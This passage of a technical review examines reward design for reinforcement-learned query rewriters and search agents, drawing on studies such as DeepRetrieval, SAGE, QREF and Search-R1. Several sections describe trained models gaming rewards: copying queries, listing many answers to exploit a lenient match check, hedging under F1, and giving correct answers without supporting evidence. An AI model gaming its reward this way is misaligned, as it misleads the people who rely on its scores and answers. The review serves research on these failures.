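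| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries with an injected answer | 22.1% | 41.5% | 4.6% |
| Answer in the top 20, original question | 63.0% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Answer in the top 20, DeepRetrieval | 72.7% | 80.6% | 72.9% |
| Effect of removing injected answers | Performance stayed strong | Performance dropped significantly | Little effect |

The paper's appendix gives higher injection rates of 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%, without explaining the difference. The datasets rank in the same order in both versions, but the true rates are uncertain.

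The method also counts only correct guesses. If the reference answer is "Uppsala", a wrong guess of "Gothenburg" would pass as an ordinary search term. The rates therefore leave out wrong guesses, and it is unknown how many there were or how much harm they did. The comparison with cleaned queries is also biased. A query built around a guessed answer may work badly once the answer is removed, and a model that had never guessed might have written a better query. The drop on TriviaQA could therefore overstate how much the rewriter depended on its guesses.

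### Useful knowledge or confirmation

Jiang and colleagues view injection fairly positively, describing it as adaptive behavior because the model guessed often on TriviaQA, where guessing helped, and rarely on SQuAD, where it didn't. People search this way too. Someone who thinks Lindqvist was born in Uppsala will type "Uppsala" to check, and if the search finds the passage, they gain a source. But they also warn that injection can inflate retrieval scores. If the model already knew the answer, the search mostly confirmed it, so a good score on TriviaQA partly measures the model's memory.

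If injection is just one of several ways the rewriter improves queries, rewriting should still help with questions the model can't answer. If most of the benefit comes from knowing the answer, rewriting should help much less with those questions, or do harm.

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*. They retrained DeepRetrieval and compared it with a method that needs no training. That method prompts a language model to write a short document that addresses the question, then adds the document to the query. The prompt explicitly asks for the kind of guess that DeepRetrieval includes in its queries without being asked.

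| Answer in the top 20 with BM25, in % | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 63.0 | 76.4 | 71.1 |
| DeepRetrieval, 3 billion parameters | 73.2 | 79.8 | 72.1 |
| Document by the same model, untrained | 70.8 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| Document by GPT-4o-mini | 80.7 | 84.1 | 69.7 |

The new run of DeepRetrieval comes close to the original results. The generated documents help on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where injection was common, and hurt on SQuAD, where it was rare. GPT-4o-mini, which presumably knows more answers, also gains more. At equal size, the trained rewriter beats the untrained model on all three datasets, by the widest margin on SQuAD. This suggests that reinforcement learning did help, and part of the gain may have come from learning when not to inject an answer.

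On one dataset, Natural Questions, using a better retriever helped more than rewriting the queries. E5, a dense retriever, finds an answer for 86.1% of the original queries, 23 points more than BM25, whereas the rewriter gained 10 points. Training a rewriter for E5 gave almost no further gain. Scores went from 86.1% to 85.8% on Natural Questions, from 83.5% to 82.8% on TriviaQA, and from 70.2% to 70.3% on SQuAD. Jiang and colleagues had called their method retriever-agnostic because it also improved results with dense retrievers on most of their benchmarks, though some of those gains were 0.1 points or less. Xu and colleagues found a large gain with a dense retriever on FEVER, from 75.8 to 85.5 in NDCG@10, and small or no gains elsewhere.

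A more direct test separates the questions a model can answer from those it can't. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They first asked the model each question without a search, then had it write a document to add to the query.

| Change in NDCG@10 from adding the document | Answer unknown | Answer known |
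| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| Natural Questions, dense | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| MS MARCO, BM25 | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| MS MARCO, dense | −14.1 | −8.2 |

Retrieval improved in every row when the model knew the answer, and sometimes when it didn't. With BM25 on Natural Questions, most of the gain remained when the model did not know the answer, probably because a wrong document about the right subject still contains many of the right words. The same documents made retrieval worse with a dense retriever. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, BM25 gained slightly more when the model didn't know the answer than when it did. Abe and colleagues also tried a method that only paraphrases the question. On MS MARCO with BM25, it was the best method for questions the model couldn't answer, where it at least did no harm, but among the weaker methods for questions the model could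 answer.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, reached a harsher conclusion with fact-checking claims. They checked whether the generated document contained a sentence that followed from the gold evidence, which suggests that the model had seen the relevant facts in training. With GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, the documents for 76% of the claims contained such a sentence. BM25 recall@5 was 40.5% for those claims and 23.8% for the rest, compared with 31% without generated text. They conclude that benchmarks built on Wikipedia and other familiar sources may exaggerate the benefit of generated text, and that the benefit may not extend to niche or new facts.

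The 31% covers all the claims, though, and those the model knows little about may also be harder for BM25. In that case, the generated text doesn't cause all of the gap. Abe and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each group of questions against its own baseline, so their smaller effects are better evidence. Neither study tested a rewriter trained on a retrieval reward. Such training might make a model more careful, because wrong guesses lower its reward, or more willing to guess, because right guesses raise it so much.

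Guessed answers help DeepRetrieval with BM25, and removing them would make it worse on TriviaQA. But people mostly use search for things the model does not know, and on those questions the gains are smaller and sometimes turn into losses. A score averaged over familiar quiz questions hides this. Testing on documents written after the model's training data ended would show it more clearly, as would counting wrong guesses.

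### Rewriters after DeepRetrieval

Some later systems changed the labels in ways that leave less room for guessing. RL-QR, which Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, trains a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,145 internal company documents. A larger model reads each document and writes a situation in which someone would need it, along with a question and an answer. The document becomes the gold document for that question, so no one has to label anything by hand. The reward is NDCG. A guessed answer gets no reward unless it retrieves the gold document, and the rewriter is unlikely to have memorized private company files. Missing labels remain a problem, however, because each question has only one gold document.

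RL-QR also subtracts a penalty for redundant output, calculated as the length of the whole output minus the length of the marked query. The penalty therefore covers only text outside the query and does not discourage overlong queries. A query that repeated "ovarian atrophy" fifty times would incur no penalty if the output contained nothing else.

*BRIDGE* (2026) sets a firmer limit of 200 words per query. It trains a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, with NDCG as the reward, to turn a question plus a description of an image into a search query. Adding the rewriter to an existing image-and-text retriever raised NDCG@10 from 27.6 to 33.3 on a benchmark of 2,803 technical questions. The paper does not isolate the effect of the limit, so the gain is little evidence of whether shorter queries retrieve better. *BRIDGE* also mentions ConvSearch-R1, which uses GRPO to rewrite questions in conversations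 without human-written examples.

Cha and colleagues report relative gains in NDCG@3 of 9% for keyword search and 11% for a retriever that works on images of pages. (*BRIDGE* reports gains of up to 3.9 times for RL-QR on keyword retrievers, which may come from a later version of the work.) Cha and colleagues found no improvement for dense retrieval or for a hybrid of dense and keyword search. Together with Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests that rewriters trained on retrieval scores help BM25 fairly reliably and dense retrievers only in some cases.

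One likely reason is that it's easier to learn what BM25 responds to. *When should I search more* (2026) compares rewriters trained with different retrievers and finds that the ones trained with BM25 tend to write a single query listing every relevant keyword. It also finds that rewrites by people and strong general-purpose models, which read better, retrieve less. A long list of keywords can therefore work well with BM25 and is not always a sign that training has gone wrong.

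Such habits may not carry over to another search engine. Cha and colleagues took a rewriter trained for dense text retrieval and used it with a retriever for page images. NDCG@3 fell from 73.84 with the users' original questions to 42.29 with the rewritten ones. The team recommends training a separate rewriter for each retriever.

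## SAGE: a rewriter that copied the user's query

Rewriters trained with dense retrievers often retrieve hardly better than the original query, and copying may be part of the reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, retrained Jiang and colleagues' DeepRetrieval and a second method, DMQR-RAG, with a dense retriever called BGE. They report that the models tended to return the user's query unchanged. (This is a different team from the one behind *Beyond Outcome Reward*, whose first author is also called Wang.)

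### How copying takes over

On HotpotQA, the original queries reach an NDCG@10 of 0.663. Before training, rewrites by Qwen3-4B, the model used in these experiments, score 0.637. So at the start of training, rewriting lowers the reward on average, and copying the query is safer.

GRPO can reinforce this copying. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts copy the query and one tries a rewrite that retrieves less. The rewrite gets an advantage of −3.87 and each copy gets 0.26. Once all 16 rollouts are copies, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the question provides no training signal to try anything else.

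Wang and colleagues suggest that another cause is that many strong retrievers were trained on these same benchmarks, which makes them sensitive to phrasing, so even a sensible rewording can lower the score sharply. DMQR-RAG's prompt also includes an instruction to keep the query if the model can't find a better one.

The team does not report how often either retrained method copied. DeepRetrieval's scores are close to those of the original queries, as one would expect if it mostly copied them. DMQR-RAG scored 0.581 on HotpotQA and 0.181 on NFCorpus, a medical dataset. Both scores are far below those of the original queries, so it can't have copied most of them when tested.

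### Three rewards and two remedies

SAGE, the team's own method, gives Qwen3-4B a choice of five rewriting strategies: add related terms, clarify ambiguous names, break up a multi-step question, cut the query to its keywords, or turn a claim into a neutral question. The model outputs a query and the number of the strategy it used. The prompt has instructions to include intermediate facts but not assumed answers. In one of its examples, "the CEO of SpaceX" becomes "Elon Musk, the CEO of SpaceX". A model could therefore add "Rutgers University" from memory to the question about Sang-Wook Cheong.

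The base reward comes in three versions. The first is plain NDCG@10. The second, Strategic Credit Shaping (SCS), ranks the strategies by the average score of their rollouts and divides each score by its strategy's rank:

SCS reward = NDCG@10 / rank of the chosen strategy

Suppose two rollouts that add terms score 0.9 and 0.5, and two that cut the query to keywords score 0.8 and 0.4. Adding terms has the higher average, so its rollouts keep their scores, while the other two scores are halved to 0.4 and 0.2. The rewrite that scored 0.8 now gets a lower reward than the one that scored 0.5.

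The third version, Contrastive Reward Shaping (CRS), subtracts a baseline, such as the median score of the rollouts:

CRS reward = NDCG@10 − baseline

Subtracting the same number from every reward in a group should make no difference under GRPO, because the group's mean falls by that number too and the advantages stay the same. *GRAPE* (2025), which trains a rewriter on the ranks of the retrieved documents, also analyses this property.

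| NDCG@10 | HotpotQA | NFCorpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original query | 0.6633 | 0.3677 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.6366 | 0.3527 |
| DeepRetrieval, retrained | 0.6681 | 0.3676 |
| SAGE with plain NDCG@10 | 0.6894 | 0.3776 |
| SAGE with SCS | 0.6955 | 0.3967 |
| SAGE with CRS | 0.6918 | 0.4035 |

On NFCorpus, CRS beats plain NDCG@10 by 0.026. This gain doesn't follow from the formula and is probably due to chance or some other difference between the runs. The team left FEVER and SciFact, another fact-checking dataset, out of the training experiments because the original queries already scored high or because small gains would have taken too much exploration. The table therefore covers datasets chosen because they left room for improvement.

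SAGE has two remedies for copying. One is a fixed penalty p:

final reward = base reward − p if the rewrite is identical to the original query, otherwise the base reward

The other is the prompt, which encourages the model to explore different strategies and does not suggest keeping the query. Wang and colleagues tested both on HotpotQA, using SCS:

| | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
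| Prompt that allows keeping the query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt plus a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The prompt accounts for nearly all of the change. With the conservative prompt, SAGE scores about the same as the retrained DeepRetrieval, so the five strategies seem to help little if the model may also keep the query. But the model could also be copying simply because the prompt includes an instruction to keep a query it can't improve. The paper doesn't report a copy rate from before training, which would help show whether the copying came from that instruction or was reinforced by the reward.

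The team never tried the penalty with the conservative prompt, where the model copied half the queries. The penalty was tested only after the prompt had nearly eliminated copying, so its effect on a model that copies often is unknown. (The text gives the penalty as 0.05, not 0.02.)

### Near-copies and unnecessary changes

A model can avoid a penalty for exact copies with a trivial edit, such as changing "Which US state does Sang-Wook Cheong work in?" to "In which US state does Sang-Wook Cheong work?" The two queries will probably retrieve much the same pages. Wang and colleagues did not measure near-copies, so the 99.8% of queries that changed could include many trivial edits. The higher score under the exploratory prompt suggests that many of its rewrites were substantial. The penalty brought no such gain, so the additional changes may have been trivial. Counting the words that each rewrite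 shares with its original would show whether they were.

The penalty can also discourage copying when no rewrite can beat the original query. Suppose the original scores a perfect 1, half the rollouts copy it, and the other half find rewrites that also score 1. With a penalty of 0.02, the copies earn 0.98 and get an advantage of −1, while the rewrites get an advantage of 1. A penalty of 0.05 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the rewrites scored only 0.9, the copies would still get the higher advantage under either penalty. With plain NDCG@10 as the base reward, the penalty discourages copying only where a rewrite scores higher than the original or falls short of it by less than p.

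The ablation measures this harm only indirectly. NDCG@10 fell by 0.002 when the penalty was added, and Wang and colleagues suggest that forced changes to already optimal queries may be the reason. If the whole drop came from the additional 4.7% of queries that the model changed, their scores fell by about 0.04 on average. But the drop is too small to distinguish from chance, because the models trained with plain NDCG@10 and CRS also differ by 0.002 on HotpotQA, although the two rewards should train the model identically. A better test would compare the models with and without the penalty on only the questions where the original query scores 1.

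### Reward hacking or a local optimum

Wang and colleagues call copying both reward hacking and a "deceptive local optimum". The second description fits better, because the reward accurately reflects the quality of the search: a copied query that scores 0.9 does put the right documents near the top of the list.

The training failure was stopping short of better rewrites, which were achievable, since changing the prompt raised the score from 0.671 to 0.694. Copying could still be called an exploit, because users expect a rewriter to improve queries. The retrained DeepRetrieval generated 232 tokens per HotpotQA question for almost no gain, and the reward didn't account for those tokens. But copying is the right output when no rewrite can beat the original question.

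In other settings too, rewrites often fail to improve on the original query. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter built at TikTok for video search. Its reward comes from the search engine's own relevance model rather than gold documents, and that model scores each rewrite against videos that users clicked or ignored. Before training, 47.6% of the rewrites earned a higher reward than the user's query, and after four rounds of training 58.9% did. When the user's query clearly scores higher than every sampled rewrite, Wen and colleagues train the rewriter to prefer the original, whereas SAGE penalizes copying it.

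The same rewriter was also trained with a graded length penalty. During a pilot, rewrites grew longer while the reward kept rising, and many hit the length limit. The team then multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as a rewrite exceeds a target length, and by a second factor if the limit cuts the rewrite off. In a controlled comparison, average length fell from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens, and the share of rewrites that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%. Relevance to the clicked videos rose slightly, from 0.374 to 0.394. A model can't avoid this penalty by changing one word, as it can with SAGE's. A penalty for copying could likewise depend on how much of the original query a rewrite repeats.

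### Rewarding improvement over the original query

Another approach is to reward only what a rewrite adds. *TongSearch-QR* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to compute how similar a query is to each relevant document. The reward is the rewrite's average similarity minus the original query's, so a copy earns 0. But *TongSearch-QR* trains with GRPO, and the original query's similarity is the same for every rollout in a group. It therefore cancels out, like the baseline in CRS, and the reward favours the same rewrites as the similarity score alone would.

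Qin and colleagues describe their reward as immune to reward hacking, but *GRAPE* finds that rewarding similarity encourages generic words that make a query more similar to all documents, relevant or not, which raises the reward without improving the ranking. Still, the 7-billion-parameter TongSearch-QR model raised BM25's average NDCG@10 from 14.5 to 27.9 on BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to documents requires reasoning. BM25 does not use the similarity score from training, so this gain is unlikely to come only from inflated similarity.

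*QREF* makes a more detailed comparison. Its rewriter, the refiner, takes a batch of queries from a search agent and writes a better batch. Each training example lists the expected entities, such as people or places, that the agent needs to find at that step. During training, the system runs both batches. A query finds an entity if at least three of its ten results mention it, which makes a single accidental mention worthless. The reward depends on which batch found what:

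retrieval reward = (1.0 × recovered + 0.1 × preserved − 0.8 × lost − 0.2 × missed) / all expected entities

Recovered entities are those that only the refined batch finds, and lost ones are those that only the original batch finds. Both batches find the preserved entities, and neither finds the missed ones. Suppose there are four expected entities and the original batch finds two:

| Refined batch | Entities found | Reward |
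| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the original | 2 of 4 | −0.05 |
| Keeps both and recovers one | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Recovers one and loses one | 2 of 4 | 0.025 |
| Loses one | 1 of 4 | −0.275 |

If the original batch finds everything, a copy earns 0.1, the highest possible reward in that case. The reward therefore discourages copying only when the original batch misses something. A trivial edit earns no more than a copy unless it changes the results.

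The formula rewards a rewrite that finds one new entity but loses another more than a copy of the original query, although the agent ends up with no more evidence. Before averaging, finding an entity that the original missed raises the score by 1.2 points, from −0.2 to 1.0, while keeping one that it found is worth only 0.9.

The reward would also increase if the refiner guessed an entity and put its name in the query. The refiner's instructions forbid this, but the reward doesn't penalize it, and *QREF* does not report how often it happens. The formula also doesn't limit the number of queries in a batch.

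### Penalties for failed searches

A refiner that writes exact phrases and site restrictions can easily produce a search with no results. *QREF* sets the reward to −1 if the output is empty or unreadable. The same penalty applies if at least half the queries return nothing and the retrieval reward is negative. Since the retrieval reward can't fall below −0.8, a failed search always gets a lower reward than a valid but useless one. But if half the queries return nothing, the batch can still avoid the penalty if the others recover enough entities.

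*Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) uses a milder rule, giving malformed output a reward of 0, the same as a valid rewrite that leaves the gold passage below rank 100. The model learns the output format from examples before reinforcement learning starts, so a harsher penalty may be unnecessary.

### Results with two search agents

The refiner has 8 billion parameters. *QREF* first trains it to imitate rewrites by GPT-5.2, then trains it with PPO on the reward above. *QREF* tests the refiner with two existing agents, WebSailor-32B and TongyiDeepResearch, on difficult web searches in English and Chinese (BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH), multi-step tasks (GAIA) and academic questions (HLE). In every row with a refiner, a second model filters out irrelevant results.

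| Correct answers, in % | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | HLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebSailor alone | 10.8 | 19.0 | 46.2 | 12.1 |
| With refiner, imitation only | 15.6 | 22.5 | 49.6 | 13.0 |
| With refiner, after PPO | 17.6 | 25.3 | 52.1 | 15.2 |
| TongyiDeepResearch alone | 39.9 | 39.7 | 74.4 | 27.6 |
| With refiner, imitation only | 44.4 | 48.1 | 74.4 | 28.1 |
| With refiner, after PPO | 45.6 | 49.5 | 77.8 | 27.7 |

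The reward's contribution, measured as the difference between imitation and PPO, is 2 to 3 points with WebSailor and −0.4 to 3.4 points with TongyiDeepResearch. The largest gain, on GAIA, is four of 117 questions. PPO also reduced the share of queries whose results were all filtered out, from 71% to 39% for WebSailor on BrowseComp. But *QREF* does not test its reward against plain recall of the expected entities, so it is unclear whether including a comparison with the original queries in the reward helped.

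The original queries also left more room for improvement than those in HotpotQA, so copying them was a weaker strategy. GPT-4.1 judged 47% of WebSailor's query batches to be faulty, mostly because the queries omitted known constraints, were too vague or repeated each other.

### Efficiency and keeping the original query

Satouf, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *QUESTER*, write that a rewriter's reward should capture both effectiveness and efficiency. They then left efficiency out because it made no difference in early experiments. Their 4-billion-parameter model writes keywords for BM25, and its reward is a smoothed NDCG, which treats the search engine's scores as slightly uncertain:

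P(document i ranks above document j) = σ((score of i − score of j) / ν)

With ν at 0.5, the reward rises as a relevant document gets closer to overtaking an irrelevant one, even before it ranks higher, so fewer rollouts receive the same reward.

The rewriter raised average NDCG@10 from 40.2 to 45.5 on 15 datasets. In a separate speed test, search time rose from 16 to 28 milliseconds per query, not counting the time to write the query. A 64-token limit kept the output short, but the rewriter still repeated words. Although the rewriter was prompted for unique keywords, its rewrite of "veggie chicken" contains "chicken" twelve times. The system merges the repeats into one heavily weighted term.

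Satouf and colleagues also tried adding the user's query to the finished rewrite. This keeps the original wording in the search, so the model can rewrite the query without also having to copy it. The average rose only slightly, to 45.6, but the HotpotQA score rose from 64.3 to 65.5, compared with 63.3 for the original query alone.

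## Search-R1: rewarding only the final answer

Rewards for query rewriters score the documents that a query finds. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a search agent with exact match on the final answer as the only reward. Everything the agent learns about when to search and what to search for comes from that reward.

### A rollout, step by step

The prompt tells the model to reason first and then either search or answer. To search, the model writes a query between two markers, and the program adds the retriever's top three passages to the text. The rollout ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers, or after four actions. If the model neither searches nor answers, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink, which also counts as an action.

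One published example asks in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The agent went through these steps:

1. It searched for "Curious fragrance information" and found that the singer is Britney Spears.
2. It searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and found McComb, Mississippi.
3. It searched for "McComb, Mississippi location", which confirmed the state.
4. It answered "McComb, Mississippi".

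A model trained on the same questions without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

The third search was unnecessary, because the second had already returned both the city and the state. Jin and colleagues describe it as self-verification. The rollout earns a reward of 1 with or without it. *CriticSearch* (2025) attributes the collapse of a training run after about 400 steps to this uniform credit, because weak searches in successful rollouts earned as much as good ones. Scoring each search separately reduced the problem.

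### Leaving retrieved text out of the update

Like the agent in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Search-R1 learns only from the text it wrote, because retrieved tokens are masked, or left out of the loss. Without masking, training would make the model more likely to produce Wikipedia passages that happened to appear in successful rollouts. Masking raised the average score from 34.3% to 43.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.2% to 30.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

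Search-R1 trains with PPO by default, with the same small KL penalty as DeepRetrieval. Jin and colleagues left out a reward for correct format because their models already followed the format well. They also avoided a neural network for judging answers, partly because of the extra computation.

### Results on seven datasets

The training questions come from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. The retriever is E5, which searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. E5 is also the dense retriever whose results DeepRetrieval's rewriter could hardly improve. Jin and colleagues started from base Qwen2.5 models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruct versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models, and its last four datasets consist of multi-hop questions.

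| Exact match, in % | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Musique | Bamboogle | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One search, no training (instruct) | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Trained without search (base) | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 39.3 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
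| Search-R1 (base) | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

Jin and colleagues report a relative improvement of 41% over the untrained system that searches once, but they compare a trained base model with an untrained instruct model. When both rows use the instruct model, the relative improvement is 27%, and the gain on PopQA is only half a percentage point. Comparing the second and fourth rows is a better test of what searching adds, since both start from the base model and learn from the same questions. Between those rows, the average rises from 27.6% to 43.1%.

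The average rose from 37.5% with one passage per search to 43.1% with three, then fell to 40.0% with five, even though the top five passages always include the top three. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra passages were often irrelevant and may have discouraged the model from using what it retrieved. Retrieving more passages therefore helps only up to a point, and a recall reward would not reflect where that point is.

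### Adding a reward for retrieval

Two months later, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested whether a retrieval reward would improve Search-R1. Their reward depends on whether the answer matches exactly, whether the output has the right format, and whether the retrieved passages contain the reference answer (an answer hit). The weight λf sets the reward for format, and λr sets the reward for an answer hit.

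| Rollout | Reward | 3 billion parameters (λf = 0.2, λr = 0.1) | 7 billion parameters (λf = 0.4, λr = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, right format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, wrong format | 1 − λf | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer, right format, answer hit | λf + λr | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, right format, no hit | λf | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hit matters only when the answer is wrong. It is meant to give a useful signal for rollouts that searched well and then failed. The comparison uses base models, and both columns of scores include the format reward:

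| Average exact match over seven datasets, in % | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The retrieval reward lowered the score in three of the four settings and raised it by 0.3 points in the other. Jin and colleagues offer two explanations. The answer reward may already teach the model to write good queries, because a search that finds the right information makes a correct answer more likely. That would explain why adding the retrieval reward didn't help. The string check may also be too restrictive and pull the model away from search strategies that the answer reward alone would have produced, which would explain the lower scores.

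The formula suggests another reason for the losses. Suppose five rollouts of the smaller model all answer the question about Sang-Wook Cheong's state with "New York", but only one retrieved a page mentioning New Jersey. That rollout gets a reward of 0.3 and the other four get 0.2, so under GRPO its advantage is 2.0 and theirs is −0.5. Training then makes the good search more likely, as intended, but it also makes the wrong answer more likely, because the advantage applies to every token in the rollout.

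Jin and colleagues also tried λr at 0.3 and 0.5, and the score fell as the weight rose. At 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model received a reward of 0.9 for a wrong answer after a hit, so answering correctly added only 0.1.

The experiment is good evidence against this bonus, but weaker evidence against recall rewards in general. It used answer hits, which include false positives, instead of the gold documents that HotpotQA provides. It also gave one score to the whole rollout, so the reward did not show which search had found the evidence.

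The format reward was more successful. On its own it raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average from 30.3% to 38.9% with PPO, presumably because a model that cannot write a valid query cannot search. It helped the base models most and lowered scores in several instruct-model runs. A format reward also inflates the training reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one run combined F1 with 0.1 points for a wrong answer in the right format. It reached a higher training reward than the run with F1 alone (0.358 vs. 0.314) but a slightly lower exact-match rate (20.5% vs. 21.9%).

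### Searching only when it helps

Outcome-only training needs no document labels and few training questions. The 3-billion-parameter model in the May study averaged 37.3% when trained on 1,000 questions and 38.4% when trained on 10,000. With only one training question, it did not learn to search.

The other advantage is that the agent earns no reward for a search unless it leads to a correct answer. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this by training the 7-billion-parameter model with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching and answered 24.1% of the questions correctly from memory. With BM25, it gradually searched more, apparently to make up for weak results, and scored 35.2%. With E5, it searched a moderate number of times and scored 43.0%.

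Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, began training by rewarding the search instead of the answer. For the first 350 questions, their agent earned 0.5 for searching at least once, regardless of what the search returned or what the agent answered. They did this to teach the agent how to call the search engine. An agent trained only on this reward would have no reason to stop searching if the engine returned random passages. In the second stage, they replaced this reward with one for the answer.

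However, an outcome-only reward doesn't discourage unnecessary searches. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the Xu team that retrained DeepRetrieval) retrained Search-R1 with several algorithms. On the three single-hop question datasets, the agent trained with PPO averaged 1.96 searches per question and the one trained with REINFORCE averaged 1.02. Both answered 52.0% of questions correctly, so the extra searches did not improve accuracy. The developers of DeSA, a later search agent, counted faulty searches in agents trained on exact match.

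An agent can also give a correct answer that its search results don't support. One question in the May study was which American animator's style the 1991 film *Delicatessen* follows. According to a page from the agent's first search, Terry Gilliam had presented the film in North America. The second search returned a page about a different animator, Joseph Barbera. The agent then stated that it had found the film was in Gilliam's style, although the published excerpts don't mention style. "Terry Gilliam" is the reference answer, so this rollout would have received the full reward in training.

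### Long answers and two kinds of match

Agents can exploit answer rewards too. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a language model in place of the search engine, to avoid paying for hundreds of thousands of real searches. In preliminary experiments, they used what they call exact match as the reward. The agents often wrote very long answers, which were more likely to contain the correct one, and Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking.

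Adding names to an answer can help only if the program checks whether the reference appears somewhere in the answer. Song and colleagues use this check for evaluation and call it cover exact match. Under exact match as defined earlier, the whole answer must equal the reference, so any added name reduces the reward to 0. Sun and colleagues define exact match in this strict sense when they describe their evaluation, but the behavior they observed only makes sense if the reward in the early experiments used the looser check.

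Suppose the reference answer is "New Jersey":

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New York | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New Jersey, New York or Pennsylvania | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All 50 states | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

Under cover exact match, an agent with no information about Cheong can earn the full reward by listing every state. Sun and colleagues switched to word-level F1, which gives that list almost no reward because 58 of its 60 words are wrong.

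F1 still rewards some hedging. Take the invented painter Ada Lindqvist again, and suppose the agent thinks Uppsala and Gothenburg are equally likely to be her birthplace. Naming one city earns 0.5 on average. Naming both, without even an "or" between them, always earns 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. With one-word names, adding a second guess raises the expected F1 whenever its probability is more than half that of the first:

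(2/3) × (p₁ + p₂) > p₁ whenever p₂ > p₁ / 2

Strict exact match gives no reward for listing both, but *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) considers it too strict and describes F1 as the more common training reward.

Xu and colleagues compared the two rewards directly, using strict exact match. In the first 250 training steps, answers were 18% longer on average under F1, a small increase that fits mild hedging better than long lists. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on F1 scored lower than the one trained on exact match, both on exact match (39.1% compared with 42.2%) and on F1 itself (47.1% compared with 49.6%).

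The agent trained on F1 failed mainly by answering far fewer questions. When its training score collapsed, its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues point out that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn 0. But guessing still earns more reward on average than not answering, so the agent was losing reward, which makes this a failure of training rather than reward hacking. In *EchoSpec*, by contrast, exact match led the agent to almost stop abstaining.

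Xu and colleagues fixed the collapse by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent gave no answer and another 0.1 if it never searched. The 7-billion-parameter agent then reached 42.9% exact match and 52.5% F1, better than with either reward alone. But the second penalty applies even when the agent already knows the answer and gives it from memory, so it reintroduces a small reward for searching itself.

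### Correct answers with less evidence

On harder questions, outcome-only training can lead an agent to search too little. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chaining the Evidence* with agents of 4 and 30 billion parameters that could search the web, open pages and look for keywords in them. The agents first learned to imitate 832 successful rollouts by a stronger model, then trained by GRPO on 2,234 artificial questions, each a long chain of clues. The outcome-only reward was 1 if a language model judged the final answer correct. A rollout that exceeded 64,000 tokens earned 0.

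At first the agents made fewer tool calls, which kept rollouts under the limit. Under the outcome-only reward, the number of calls then rose slightly before continuing to fall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent taking shortcuts by answering from the last few clues without checking the others.

One question starts with a charity that supports three health organizations, one of which moved into a former college in a city known for its stone buildings. Further clues lead from the city to a bus station, a highway and a scenic road beside a river. The question is who took over the road in the early 1970s. The outcome-only agent guessed that the city might be Ottawa, but it is Kingston, Ontario. The agent still recognized the road from the last clues and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", so it earned the full reward.

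To measure how much evidence supports an answer, Zhang and colleagues had a language model break each question into single facts, which they call rubrics. A judge model then makes three checks:

1. The final response must name every person, place or thing that the fact involves. Here, that includes Kingston.
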